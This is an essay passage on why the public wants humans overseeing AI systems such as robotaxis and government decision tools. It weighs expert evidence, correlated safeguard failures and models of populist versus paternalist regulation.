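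Sometimes the value judgement behind a preference doesn't deserve deference. Kahan discusses patients who fear catching HIV from an infected surgeon but calmly accept much larger risks from the operation itself. Their fear may express contempt for people with AIDS, and Kahan doesn't think the law has to respect every value a fear expresses.

Sunstein wants policy to respond to "people's values, not to their errors". Kahan could accept much of that, but most people who demand a monitor don't separate their beliefs about crashes from what they want for their city.

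### Reasons that are neither errors nor ideology

Both theories were developed mainly to explain fears about hazards such as pesticides, nuclear power and guns. People may want a human in charge of an AI system for more ordinary reasons that don't depend on a false belief about risk or a particular view of society.

The public may want someone to blame. If a human driver hits a cyclist, the police can question the driver and a court can punish them. If software is driving, the cyclist's family may face a company that blames a supplier. A human monitor would give the family a person to hold responsible, but perhaps the wrong one, as Green warns about human reviewers. A law that made the company pay for every crash its cars caused might serve the family better.

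People may want to be heard. A defendant asking for bail may need to explain that they missed a court date because their child was ill, which the form has no box for. Listening can make the decision more accurate, but a defendant who is denied bail may still care that somebody listened. The job seekers who valued an appeal just as much when the hiring system made few mistakes may have felt something similar.

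Dignity is a related reason. Some people find it degrading for a machine to decide whether they go to jail or lose their benefits, however accurate it is, because a machine can't understand what the decision means to them. This supports having an official consider each case carefully. It gives much less support to having an official approve hundreds of automated decisions a day, and it hardly applies to robotaxis, because they don't judge people.

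The simplest reason is to protect jobs, as the sponsors of the Minneapolis ordinance hoped to do.

Each of these reasons may be good without justifying an unlimited number of extra injuries. Whether they should bind a regulator is a question for political theory.

### Losing control of the tax office

People may also want to contest a decision, or to know that the government could take back a task it has handed to a machine. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how much these concerns matter. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in Britain, who each read three fictional descriptions of how their country handles tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions.

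In the baseline version, humans did the work slowly and made occasional mistakes. In a second version, an AI did it faster and more cheaply. Three further versions described the same benefits but each added a problem: the government had come to depend on the AI, people had no practical way to challenge its decisions, or nobody could tell how it reached them.

In the baseline group, 45.4% felt a lack of control, meaning they scored above the midpoint of a scale, compared with 81.6% of the group that read about dependence. (The paper also gives 45.4% as the share of the baseline group that wanted more AI in government, so one of these figures may be an error.) The average score for loss of control also rose, from 4.14 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. The other two problems had almost the same effect, with averages of 5.36 and 5.43.

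It isn't clear what people were reacting to. In the tax version, people reading about dependence also read that the government had laid off many human auditors, that the AI had made systematic errors, and that the remaining staff couldn't find the cause. They might have worried about the jobs, the errors or the dependence itself. Experts in the story also warned that the state was "dangerously dependent on AI", wording that invites alarm.

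The more revealing version described only benefits. It raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, so people seem to have believed in the benefits, but it also raised their sense of lost control by 0.36 points. People can evidently welcome an efficient system and still feel they are losing control.

### Telling the explanations apart

People may not know why they want a human involved, so seeing what changes their minds is more informative than asking for their reasons. Researchers can test whether people keep the preference after receiving correct information, whether it varies with the system's error rate, and whether another safeguard would meet the same concern.

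| Why people want a human | After correct information | As the system makes fewer errors | What else might satisfy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| They overestimate the danger | The preference fades | It fades, unless they neglect probability | Any safeguard they learn is effective |
| Machines in charge offend their view of society | It lasts | It changes little | An arrangement that fits that view, such as public ownership |
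| They want someone to listen or take responsibility | It lasts | It changes little | An appeal to a person, or a named official who must answer |
| They want to protect jobs | It lasts | It may grow, since better machines replace more people | Support for workers who lose income |

None of these questions is decisive alone. People may keep a preference after reading correct information only because they don't believe it, so researchers need to check what participants think the error rate is after reading about it.

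People may ignore the error rate because they are too frightened to think about probability, or because they want a human involved out of respect for the people affected. To tell these reasons apart, researchers can check whether people respond to the error rate in other ways. The job seekers strongly preferred systems that made fewer mistakes, so neglect of probability is a poor explanation for their wish to have a human involved.

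The third question is the most useful to a regulator, because the answer can reveal a safeguard that satisfies people without the cost of involving a human in every case. But people may say a substitute would satisfy them and then keep objecting. Margolis would expect this if the reason they gave was never the real one.

An experiment by Wuttke and colleagues offers at least weak evidence that people can feel a loss of control even when they have been told that an AI performs well. People who read about an AI tax office that was quicker, cheaper and good at catching typing errors felt less in control than people who read about slow and fallible officials. Expecting the AI to do worse could fully explain this only if they disbelieved the description, and their higher trust in government suggests that they didn't.

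The experiment can't answer the second question, because its descriptions gave no error rates and mentioned errors only alongside other problems. People might feel less loss of control if they knew the AI made a tenth as many mistakes as the officials, or they might feel the same.

The researchers also offered no remedy. The obvious remedies depend on the problem, and none requires an official to check every tax return. A government that fears dependence could keep enough trained auditors to take over if the AI fails. If people can't challenge a decision, it could guarantee that a human handles their first objection, so they don't have to sue to reach one, as they did in the story. If nobody can tell how the system works, outside inspectors could examine it.

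A follow-up experiment could add each remedy separately while varying the error rate. If a guaranteed appeal restored the sense of control to its level under human officials, that would suggest that most people want a way to object and don't need a human to make every decision. If only a human auditor restored it, that would suggest a concern for dignity or a deeper objection to government by machine. Neither result would show how many wrong tax bills, or how many weeks' wait for a refund, people would accept to feel in control.

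## How far can the experts' ranking be trusted?

People who want robotaxi monitors in order to protect drivers' jobs can accept all the experts' safety figures and still want the monitors. Other people doubt the figures, and how much doubt is justified depends on how the experts got them. An expert who ranks one safeguard above another may have counted injuries over millions of trips, run a laboratory test, or made an informed guess.

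### From crash counts to informed guesses

Expert judgement is most reliable when it rests on measured outcomes over many real cases, as with robotaxi crash rates and the Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Researchers still have to choose a benchmark and decide what to count. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) discusses an early study of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no human driver. Crashes per mile could be compared with those of human drivers, but the fairness of the comparison depended on how well the human benchmark matched the places, roads and conditions in which the cars drove. The Swedish trial reported how many cancers radiologists found, but finding more cancers doesn't always save more lives.

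Tests that stand in for real use, such as the written cases on which a language model outscored doctors, are weaker evidence than measured outcomes. Researchers know the right answers in these tests and can plant errors, which they could hardly do with real patients. But people may behave differently when the consequences are real, and much of the evidence that people make good systems worse comes from such tests. So an expert can be confident that robotaxis crash less than human drivers, because that has been measured, and still have little idea how many crashes a monitor would prevent.

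The weakest evidence is opinion about events that have never happened. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants each rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24 risks from AI. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% if nobody took extra precautions.

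A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A $100 billion loss is much easier to imagine than a million deaths, so two experts who both answered 20% may have had very different events in mind. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not real-world frequencies. Participants disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record.

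Experts' past predictions give some idea of how much weight such beliefs deserve. In a 2022 tournament, 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) answered 172 questions, of which 38 now have known outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

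But they did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score was about equal to that of a forecaster at the 3rd percentile. Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to people's views on long-term risk. The tournament therefore supports listening to experts about the near future, but it doesn't show whose fears about advanced AI are justified.

### Why a better average can hide a worse tail

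Even measured outcomes can mislead when a safeguard seldom fails but can fail everywhere at once. Suppose a country must choose between two safeguards for an AI system. Safeguard A is an automated check that runs on every copy of the system. Under A, 5 people die in an ordinary year, but each year there is a 1% chance that a fault disables the check everywhere and another 1,000 people die. Safeguard B is a large team of human inspectors who work separately and make more mistakes. Under B, about 20 people die each year, in accidents unrelated to one another.

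| | A: one automated check | B: many separate inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in an ordinary year | 5 | About 20 |
| Chance of a 1,000-death disaster in any year | 1% | Practically zero |
| Expected deaths per year | 15 | 20 |
| Chance of at least one such disaster in 30 years | 26% | Practically zero |

A's expected deaths are the 5 ordinary ones plus 1% of 1,000, or 15 a year, so choosing A saves 5 lives a year on average. B is much more predictable. Because its accidents are independent, a year with more than 40 deaths would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

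Suppose researchers study both safeguards for ten years. There is a 90% chance that they see no disaster, in which case they record about 5 deaths a year under A and 20 under B. A then looks four times as safe, although its expected deaths are only a quarter lower.

The ranking also depends heavily on the 1% annual chance of a disaster. If the true chance is above 1.5%, A has more expected deaths than B. It would take about 200 years without a disaster to rule that out with 95% confidence. Experts would have to estimate the chance from engineering tests or their own judgement, so a ranking that appears to rest on measured deaths would partly rest on much weaker evidence.

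A risk-averse public, one willing to accept more expected deaths to avoid a disaster, could reasonably choose B. A thousand deaths at once can overwhelm hospitals, devastate a town, or shut down a service everyone depends on. If people count each death in a disaster as more than 1.5 ordinary deaths, they will prefer B. Someone who counts every death equally will choose A, and can fairly ask why people who die in separate accidents should matter less.

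People might also choose B because they don't trust the 1% estimate, but doubt alone doesn't justify that choice. If the true chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the average is still 1%, and A still has fewer expected deaths. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the experts have missed something important and the true figure is 10% a year. The average then rises to 1.9%, A's expected deaths rise to 24, and even someone who counts every death the same should choose B.

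Both arguments depend on the inspectors making different mistakes. If they all have the same training and look at the same misleading display, they may all miss the same fault. The case for B is also weaker if engineers can stop A from failing everywhere at once. With ten different checks, each covering a tenth of the copies and failing separately, the expected number of deaths would be the same as with A, but a single failure would kill 100 people instead of 1,000.

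Robotaxis in a fleet sometimes fail together. On March 31, 2026, more than 100 cars run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped at about the same time in Wuhan, China, and some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes (Spooky, 2026, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*). That July, Waymos that had run out of charge blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Stalled cars are far less serious than a thousand deaths, but a hundred human taxi drivers would be very unlikely to all stop in the road at once. Good crash statistics don't rule out something worse, because catastrophic crashes are so rare that even Waymo's data contain few of them (Quartz, 2026).

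### Where experts and the public differ

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public is. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 2024 surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom Pew found among the authors and presenters at 21 conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Similarly, 76% of the experts and 24% of the public expected to benefit personally.

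Yet 57% of the experts and 55% of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and both groups worried more that government regulation would be too lax than that it would go too far. So the public's wish for control can't be explained simply by how little they know about AI. However, control over AI in one's own life differs from having a human supervise a system, and the survey did not compare safeguards. The experts also disagreed among themselves. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women.

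In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands. Each participant rated 15 of 71 statements about particular uses and effects AI might have within ten years. On average, the experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. The table shows ratings for two statements that relate to human control, on a scale from −100 to +100.

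| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans can no longer control AI** | | |
| Likelihood | −24 | +18 |
| Personal risk | +44 | +57 |
| Overall value | −51 | −46 |
| **AI drives cars independently** | | |
| Likelihood | +60 | +69 |
| Personal risk | −11 | +36 |
| Overall value | +50 | +4 |

Experts and the public both thought that losing control of AI would be bad, but the public thought it much more likely. The public also saw much more risk in self-driving cars, though both groups expected them. Crash data can help settle the disagreement about cars, but no comparable data exist for loss of control.

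The groups also weighed risks and benefits differently. Perceived benefits affected the experts' overall judgement about three times as strongly as perceived risks did, and the public's about twice as strongly. Neither group is necessarily wrong, because how much a risk should count against a benefit is partly a question of values, on which computer scientists have no special authority.

Just over half of the 119 people classed as experts described their own knowledge of AI as basic or well-informed, not expert. Each person rated only some of the statements, so about 25 of them rated any one statement. Knowing about AI also doesn't make someone an authority on road safety. The answers date from early 2023 (Petrova, 2026, *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*), so experience with newer systems may have changed some of these views.

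### When experts rate the safeguards themselves

Few surveys ask experts which AI safety measures would work. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that developers of the largest AI models could take. The experts rated how well each measure would work against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, threats to public safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination.

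Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of the experts agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be. Agreement varied more for filtering a model's inputs and outputs, with 51% for one risk and 84% for another. These figures show how many experts expect a measure to work, not how well, so two measures could both get 80% agreement even if one would prevent ten times as much harm.

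Survey participants also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator supervised them. That favours audits in any comparison with human reviewers, because researchers have tested reviewers as they really perform, mistakes included. The survey can't show that experts rank audits above human oversight, because none of its 27 measures was to have a person approve or override a system's individual decisions. Uuk and colleagues call for data on how much the measures reduce incidents.

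An average can hide disagreement among experts, as a later survey shows. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, asked 54 experts about five remedies for false content made with AI. When participants rated each remedy separately on a seven-point scale, all five did fairly well, with averages from 4.57 for technical detection to 5.24 for government regulation. But when they ranked the remedies from first to fifth, the average ranks all fell between 2.98 and 3.28, close to the average of about 3 that random ranking would produce.

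Of these experts, 30% judged regulation the most effective remedy and 15% judged it the least effective. For media literacy, the shares were 26% and 24%. The experts rated regulation highest on average, but reporting only that would give a false impression of agreement. The sample was small, and only about 12% of the people invited took part, but experts disagree similarly about the future of AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts.

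The Delphi study doesn't rank safeguards either. Its participants thought that "pragmatic" precautions would reduce the chance of dangerous capabilities causing a catastrophe from about 22% to 12%. But the survey didn't ask which precautions would work, and it didn't specify them, so each expert may have imagined a different set. For the most advanced AI, these surveys contain no agreed expert ranking of safeguards for the public to reject.

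### Who holds the data

A company that wants to sell a product often holds the best data on its safety and may pay the people who analyse it. Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, points out that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research the company promotes. Waymo replied that the papers had passed peer review and that researchers can get the raw data. Peer review offers some protection, but reviewers usually check the analysis, not whether the company recorded every crash.

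Independent replication is a better answer. IIHS analysed the crash reports itself, and its results broadly matched Waymo's own research, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). IIHS still had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures, but a small error in them would not matter much. The advantage over human drivers would disappear only if Waymo had reported about three times as many miles as its cars drove.

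The companies that don't publish their mileage are a bigger worry. A company with a poor safety record has little reason to volunteer its figures, so the public evidence may come mainly from the safer companies. Waymo's good results are weak evidence that a competitor's cars are safe.

Experts without a product to sell may also have interests. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, and only 7.9% of the experts in the survey came from industry. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried than their peers. In the Pew Research Center survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at companies. The company experts may be defending their employers, or they may know more about how careful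 their employers are. People who distrust these companies may also choose not to work for them.

Repeating a survey of experts about unprecedented events can show that they still hold a belief, but not that the belief is true.

Even good reasons to distrust the experts don't show that the public's choice is better. If Waymo's figures turned out to be worthless, nobody would know how safe its cars are, but that would be no evidence that monitors prevent crashes. In the forecasting tournament, the experts' mistakes didn't make the public's predictions more accurate. People who want a monitor because they fear a fleet-wide failure also need a reason to think the monitor could deal with it. A monitor in each of the stalled cars in Wuhan might have been able to drive it out of the traffic if the manual controls still worked.

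## Should a regulator act on the public's beliefs or on the experts'?

Economists have a thought experiment in which the experts all agree, the public doesn't believe them, and an official has to decide whose beliefs should count. It leaves out most of the gaps in data that people can usually point to when they want to reject experts' advice.

### Paying to clean safe water

In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) asks readers to imagine being the director of environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. The drinking water contains a natural substance that every resident thinks may explain the town's above-average cancer rate. Each would pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The world's ten best risk assessors, several of whom work for a group that campaigns against environmental causes of cancer, find no sign that the substance causes cancer, even at much higher doses. They can't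 prove that it is harmless, but each would stake their reputation on it. The director has explained all this repeatedly and well, but the residents distrust government officials and are still frightened.

Portney then asks what removing the substance is worth. Economists generally measure a benefit by what people will pay for it, which here is $1 million a year. Measured by illness prevented, the benefit is about zero. Portney gives no answer and invites readers to send in theirs.

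The main argument for cleaning the water is that the residents all want it done and would spend their own money. Towns pay for fireworks and flower beds without evidence that they improve health. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* defends the principle behind this view, that officials can learn what people value only from the choices people freely make. On this view, an official who values the cleanup at zero instead of the residents' $1,000 is just substituting one person's judgement for that of a thousand others. The residents' fear is also real, whether or not the water is harmful.

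The case against treating the water is that residents want it treated to avoid cancer, not for its own sake, as they might want flower beds, and the treatment won't help them avoid cancer. The same money could pay for something that would, such as cancer screening. A little doubt about the experts doesn't change this much. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the substance kills one resident a year, and removing it costs $1 million a year. The treatment would prevent 0.01 deaths a year on average, so the town would be paying $100 million for each death prevented.

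Portney's second question makes the $1 million harder to defend. Suppose a factory had put the substance in the water, a survey had produced the $1,000 figure, and someone had sued. Should the factory pay $1 million a year in damages for something the experts consider harmless? Many people who would let the residents spend their own money might hesitate to make the factory pay. A rule requiring monitors in robotaxis resembles the factory case, because the company and its riders pay for a safeguard that other residents want.

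Real surveys are another reason to be careful with such figures. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2020), in *The Perception and Excessive Valuation of Small, Publicized Drinking Water Risks*, asked Americans about a chemical in plastic bottles, a weedkiller in drinking water, and traces of prescription drugs in water. People who thought their risk was high said they would pay more to reduce it, as one would expect. But even people who weren't sure they were exposed said they would pay very large amounts, and the researchers doubt that these answers measure real benefits. Portney avoids this problem by stipulating that residents really would pay, but a regulator with only a survey can't assume that.

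### The populist and the paternalist

In *Regulation in Happyville*, Salanié and Treich (2009) turned the puzzle into an economic model with two kinds of benevolent regulator. A populist regulator maximises citizens' welfare as calculated from the citizens' own beliefs about risk. ("Populist" here doesn't imply chasing votes.) A paternalistic regulator maximises it as calculated from the regulator's beliefs, which in Happyville match the experts'.

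The populist cleans the water if the treatment costs less than the residents think it is worth. Salanié and Treich show that the paternalist may also clean it, despite knowing that the water is safe, because people change their behaviour in response to what the regulator does.

The logic depends on the order of events. The regulator first decides whether to treat the water. Each household then decides what to drink, based on its own belief. Let *T* be the regulator's decision, *C*(*T*) its cost per household, and *x*(*T*) what a household does in response. Let *W* be the household's expected welfare, which depends on its behaviour, on the treatment, and on the belief about risk that goes into the calculation. That belief is *B* for the citizens and *D* for the regulator. In outline:

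- The household chooses *x* to maximise *W*(*x*, *T*; *B*).
- The populist chooses *T* to maximise *W*(*x*(*T*), *T*; *B*) − *C*(*T*).
- The paternalist chooses *T* to maximise *W*(*x*(*T*), *T*; *D*) − *C*(*T*).

The last two lines differ only in the belief used to calculate welfare. The household's behaviour follows from *B* in both, so a paternalist who ignores people's fears when working out what is good for them must still account for those fears when predicting what they will do.

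Suppose tap water is safe and free, while bottled water costs a household $200 a year. Treating the tap water costs $120 a year per household and convinces everybody that it is safe. If frightened households are buying bottled water, treatment lets them stop, and each gains $80 a year even though the tap water was already safe.

The value each regulator places on treatment depends on how frightened the household is, as the table shows. The first column gives the yearly harm, in dollars, that a household expects from untreated tap water. The household buys bottled water only if it expects more than $200 of harm.

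| Harm the household expects | What it drinks | Benefit of treatment to the populist | Benefit of treatment to the paternalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Tap water | $50 | $0 |
| $150 | Tap water | $150 | $0 |
| $250 | Bottled water | $200 | $200 |
| $1,000 | Bottled water | $200 | $200 |

If treatment costs $120, both regulators would leave the water untreated in the first row and treat it in the last two. They disagree only in the second row, where people are worried but haven't changed their behavior. The populist's benefit stops rising at $200 because nobody would pay more for treatment than for bottled water that solves the same problem. Portney's residents, who would pay $1,000, must have no cheap alternative, perhaps because they also worry about cooking and washing. If they can't avoid the water at all, the populist counts the full $1,000 as a benefit, while the paternalist counts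 none of it.

People spend money to avoid good tap water. Manny Teodoro, a researcher interviewed in L&S Magazine, noticed kiosks selling drinking water all over Houston, Dallas, Denver and Los Angeles, cities with excellent water utilities. Most of the kiosks were in poor, non-white neighbourhoods. David Switzer, a former student of his, found that people who distrust government are more likely to drink bottled water. Some of them may have good reason to avoid the tap, since old pipes inside a building can contaminate water that was clean when it left the treatment plant.

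### Informing people instead

If an information campaign costing $10 per household ended the fear, it would save $190 per household, compared with $80 from treatment. A paternalist would then inform people and leave the water untreated. If the campaign persuades only a share *i* of households, it saves $200*i* − $10 per household on average, which is still more than $80 as long as *i* is above 45%.

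In Happyville, treatment is still worth considering because the director has already tried and failed to persuade residents that the water is safe. But residents who didn't believe officials about the water may not believe them when they say the filter works. If fewer than 60% of households go back to drinking tap water, treatment costs more than it saves.

The same applies to AI safeguards. Publishing crash data is cheap and may be enough to reassure people who believe it. An expensive safeguard is justified as a response to fear only if it changes the behaviour of people the data didn't convince, and whether it will is an empirical question.

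### When a mistaken belief matters

A paternalist also has a reason to act when people underestimate a risk. Suppose the water really is dangerous and does $500 worth of harm a year to a household that drinks it. Households that know this buy bottled water, so treatment saves each of them $200. Households that think the water is safe drink it, so treatment spares each of them $500 worth of harm.

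| | Households think the water is safe | Households think the water is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The water is safe | Treatment saves $0 | Treatment saves $200 |
| The water is dangerous | Treatment saves $500 | Treatment saves $200 |

In both rows, treatment is worth more when households are wrong. *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* shows more generally that the best policy often depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk. A city might therefore have as much reason to worry about residents who trust robotaxis too much and step out in front of them as about residents who refuse to ride.

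Yet a large error can be harmless if it doesn't change what anyone does. In the first table, some households expected $150 of harm from safe water but still drank from the tap. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues, using women's risk of breast cancer as an example, that the gap between the believed and true probability of illness does not determine how good the resulting treatment is. Patients may also know things about themselves that official guidelines leave out. So a regulator who learns that the public overestimates a risk still has to find out how the error affects what people do.

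Fear can also do harm without changing behaviour. Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, argues that people's well-being depends on both the objective and the perceived risk. Perceived risk matters because fear is unpleasant in itself and because it affects what people do. The harm to a household is then roughly the sum of three things:

illness that actually occurs + money and effort spent avoiding the risk + distress

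The paternalist in the first table left out the distress. Including it can change the decision about households that expected $150 of harm but kept drinking tap water. If relieving their worry is worth more than $120 a year, treatment is worth its cost even though none of them buys bottled water. The worry is hard to price, because the $150 those households would pay covers both avoiding the illness they expect and relief from worrying about it, and only the relief is a real benefit when the water is safe.

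The moral premise, which Johansson-Stenman had set out earlier in *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?* (2003), is that policy should serve people's expected welfare and not their preferences as such, and that this sometimes requires paternalism. The later article also considers taxes that correct mistakes that harm the people who make them, such as a tax on fatty food. Such a tax changes what people do without having to change what they believe. The equivalent for an exaggerated fear would be a subsidy, such as cheaper robotaxi rides for nervous passengers. That might cost less than a monitor in every car, and a free first ride would also let people see for themselves what it is like.

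### Problems with both regulators

Real regulators are sometimes wrong, unlike the paternalist in these examples, who is always right about the water. *Suboptimal paternalism* reports an experiment in which some participants could restrict another person's choices. On average, the restrictions made the choices worse. Participants who were better at the task were more likely to restrict choices helpfully when they stepped in, but no more likely than others to step in. An expert agency should do better than these volunteers, but good intentions and official status don't guarantee that it will.

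Regulators may also mistake a difference in taste for an error. Viscusi and Gayer (2016), in *Rational Benefit Assessment for an Irrational World*, give the example of fuel economy rules. If officials assume that drivers care only about fuel costs, someone who buys a fast car that uses a lot of fuel seems irrational, when they may simply like acceleration. An official who considers only crash rates could make the same mistake about a passenger who enjoys having a driver to talk to. Officials may also underestimate what people know. An article on risk perceptions published by the Cato Institute criticises American workplace regulators for assuming that workers don't know the dangers of their jobs, when workers' beliefs about risk closely follow the accident rates in their industries.

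Viscusi and Gayer still disagree with the populist. They argue that regulators shouldn't make airlines safer just because passengers overestimate the danger of flying. Where people exaggerate a risk, the government should try to correct the belief. They propose measuring benefits by what people would choose if they were fully informed and acted in their own interest, so that people's tastes count but their false beliefs don't. The benefit in Happyville would then be about zero, because informed residents would pay nothing. If a robotaxi passenger knew the crash rate and still wanted a human in the car, that preference would count, and the benefit would be whatever the passenger would pay to have the human there.

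The paternalist's formula would also justify deception, unless it counted the damage done when people found out. If treatment is useful only because it makes people feel safe, a fake filter would work just as well and cost almost nothing. Likewise, a city could hire people to sit in robotaxis behind steering wheels that aren't connected to anything. Berg (2018) argues that when governments try to steer people's choices, people rationally become more sceptical of experts and official information, because hidden aims might also be influencing the policy. Some scepticism is healthy, but too much makes it harder for officials to warn people about real dangers. An honest regulator can still treat water that is already safe, but has to say that it is doing so because people are afraid.

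Salanié and Treich (2005) point out in *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism* that citizens also differ from one another in how they perceive risk, and that authorities may lack the credibility to bring those perceptions into line. Suppose 70% of households fear the water and buy bottles. In a town of 1,000 households, treatment saves them $140,000 and costs $120,000, so it passes the paternalist's test. But each of the 300 households that were never afraid pays $120 for nothing, and the town can't easily treat the water for frightened residents alone. A taxi company could offer monitored cars to nervous passengers at a higher fare, though this wouldn't help a nervous cyclist.

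### When a weaker safeguard prevents more harm

The equivalent of bottled water here is whatever people do when they avoid an AI system, such as driving themselves or putting off a scan. If the system is safer than that alternative, a safeguard can prevent harm just by persuading more people to use the system.

The total benefit of a safeguarded system is then its uptake multiplied by its effectiveness per use, meaning how much harm it prevents each time someone uses it instead of the alternative. Let *u*₁ and *g*₁ be the uptake and effectiveness per use with a visible safeguard, and *u*₂ and *g*₂ the same quantities with a less visible one. The visible safeguard prevents more harm when *u*₁*g*₁ > *u*₂*g*₂, or

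*g*₁ / *g*₂ > *u*₂ / *u*₁

A weaker safeguard protects more overall only if its effectiveness, as a fraction of the stronger one's, exceeds the stronger one's uptake divided by its own. Suppose 73% of people would use a system with a human in control and 66% would use it without one. Since 66 / 73 is about 0.90, the version with a human has to be at least about 90% as effective per use as the version without one.

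Whether one safeguard is 90% as effective as another depends heavily on what people would use instead. Suppose people's own cars cause 10 serious injuries per million trips, robotaxis with an audited standard cause 4, and robotaxis with a monitor cause 5. The audited cars prevent 6 injuries per million trips and the monitored cars prevent 5, so the monitored cars are 83% as effective and need more than 20% more riders to prevent more injuries overall. If people's own cars caused 30 injuries per million trips, the audited cars would prevent 26 and the monitored cars 25, so the monitored cars would need just over 4% more riders. When the alternative is more dangerous, the difference between safeguards matters less and getting people to use the system matters more. The same reasoning applies to anything else that attracts riders, including the lower fares a company can charge if it doesn't have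 to pay monitors.

The uptakes of 66% and 73%, which only illustrate the calculation, come from Sele and Chugunova's online experiment, in which people chose an algorithm's estimates slightly more often if they could adjust them. Participants who turned the algorithm down received equally accurate estimates from another person, so the higher uptake didn't improve accuracy, and a wrong guess put no one in danger. The result also depends heavily on how much human control raises uptake. If it raised uptake from 66% to only 68%, the weaker version would have to be 97% as effective, but if it raised uptake to 78%, 85% would be enough.

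Viscusi and Gayer warn against applying such numbers from experiments directly to policy. They argue that behavioural studies are often better at showing that an effect exists than at showing how large it will be elsewhere. For example, people in environmental surveys typically demand several times as much money to accept a loss as they would pay to avoid it, and one review put the average ratio at 7.2. But when researchers studied workers who moved to more or less dangerous jobs, they found no statistically significant gap between the extra pay workers required for more risk and the pay they gave up for less. Actual uptake of monitored and unmonitored robotaxis could differ just as much from the results of any survey or experiment.

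Trust can also affect how well a system works for the people who do use it. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a 2026 experiment by Reis and colleagues in which participants reported the symptoms of a fictional medical case. Those who believed they were writing to an AI gave poorer descriptions than those who believed they were writing to a doctor. A diagnostic system relies on what patients tell it, so distrust could make it less accurate in a way that standard tests of the software wouldn't detect. If a visible doctor encouraged people to describe their symptoms more fully, *g* would rise as well as *u*. But the experiment compared an AI with a doctor, so it doesn't show what happens when patients know that both are involved.

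### What happens after a visible failure

Uptake may also depend on how people react when something goes wrong. The same Cambridge account covers *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which reports two studies. An adverse event is an injury caused by medical care rather than by the patient's disease. The first study compared reactions to events that involved an AI, a human doctor, or both. Participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to say they would take legal action, when an AI was involved than when only a doctor was.

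The second study compared three ways for a doctor and an AI to work together: the AI did the main task with limited oversight, the doctor reviewed the AI's result, or the doctor used the AI's output while making an independent assessment. With the third arrangement, participants blamed the hospital significantly less and were less likely to say they would complain. A doctor who only signs off on an AI's output may therefore reassure people less than one who also examines the patient's case.

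The threat of lawsuits matters because hospitals decide whether to use AI at all. American patients file about 17,000 malpractice lawsuits a year, resulting in $4 billion in payouts. A hospital that expects more lawsuits after AI errors may reject a system that would injure fewer patients overall. If keeping a doctor actively involved reduces the threat of lawsuits, more hospitals may adopt the system and more patients may benefit.

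But the participants were judging who was responsible, not how many people the system harms. A hospital could reduce complaints by giving doctors a more prominent role, even if the doctors caught no more errors. It would then have less reason to fix the AI. The studies measured blame and intended complaints, so they don't show whether patients would avoid the hospital afterwards. They support the idea that people react worse to failures involving AI, but they don't provide a figure for the uptake formula.

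### How reassurance can backfire

The uptake argument works only if the system is safer than what people would otherwise use. Suppose a medical chatbot misses 2 more emergencies per 1,000 users than a nurse on the phone would, and having a doctor skim its answers reduces that excess to 1.5 per 1,000. If the doctor's presence doubles the number of users from 1,000 to 2,000, the number of extra missed emergencies rises from 2 to 3. The safeguard makes each use safer but increases the total harm, because it draws in people who would otherwise have used the safer nurse line.

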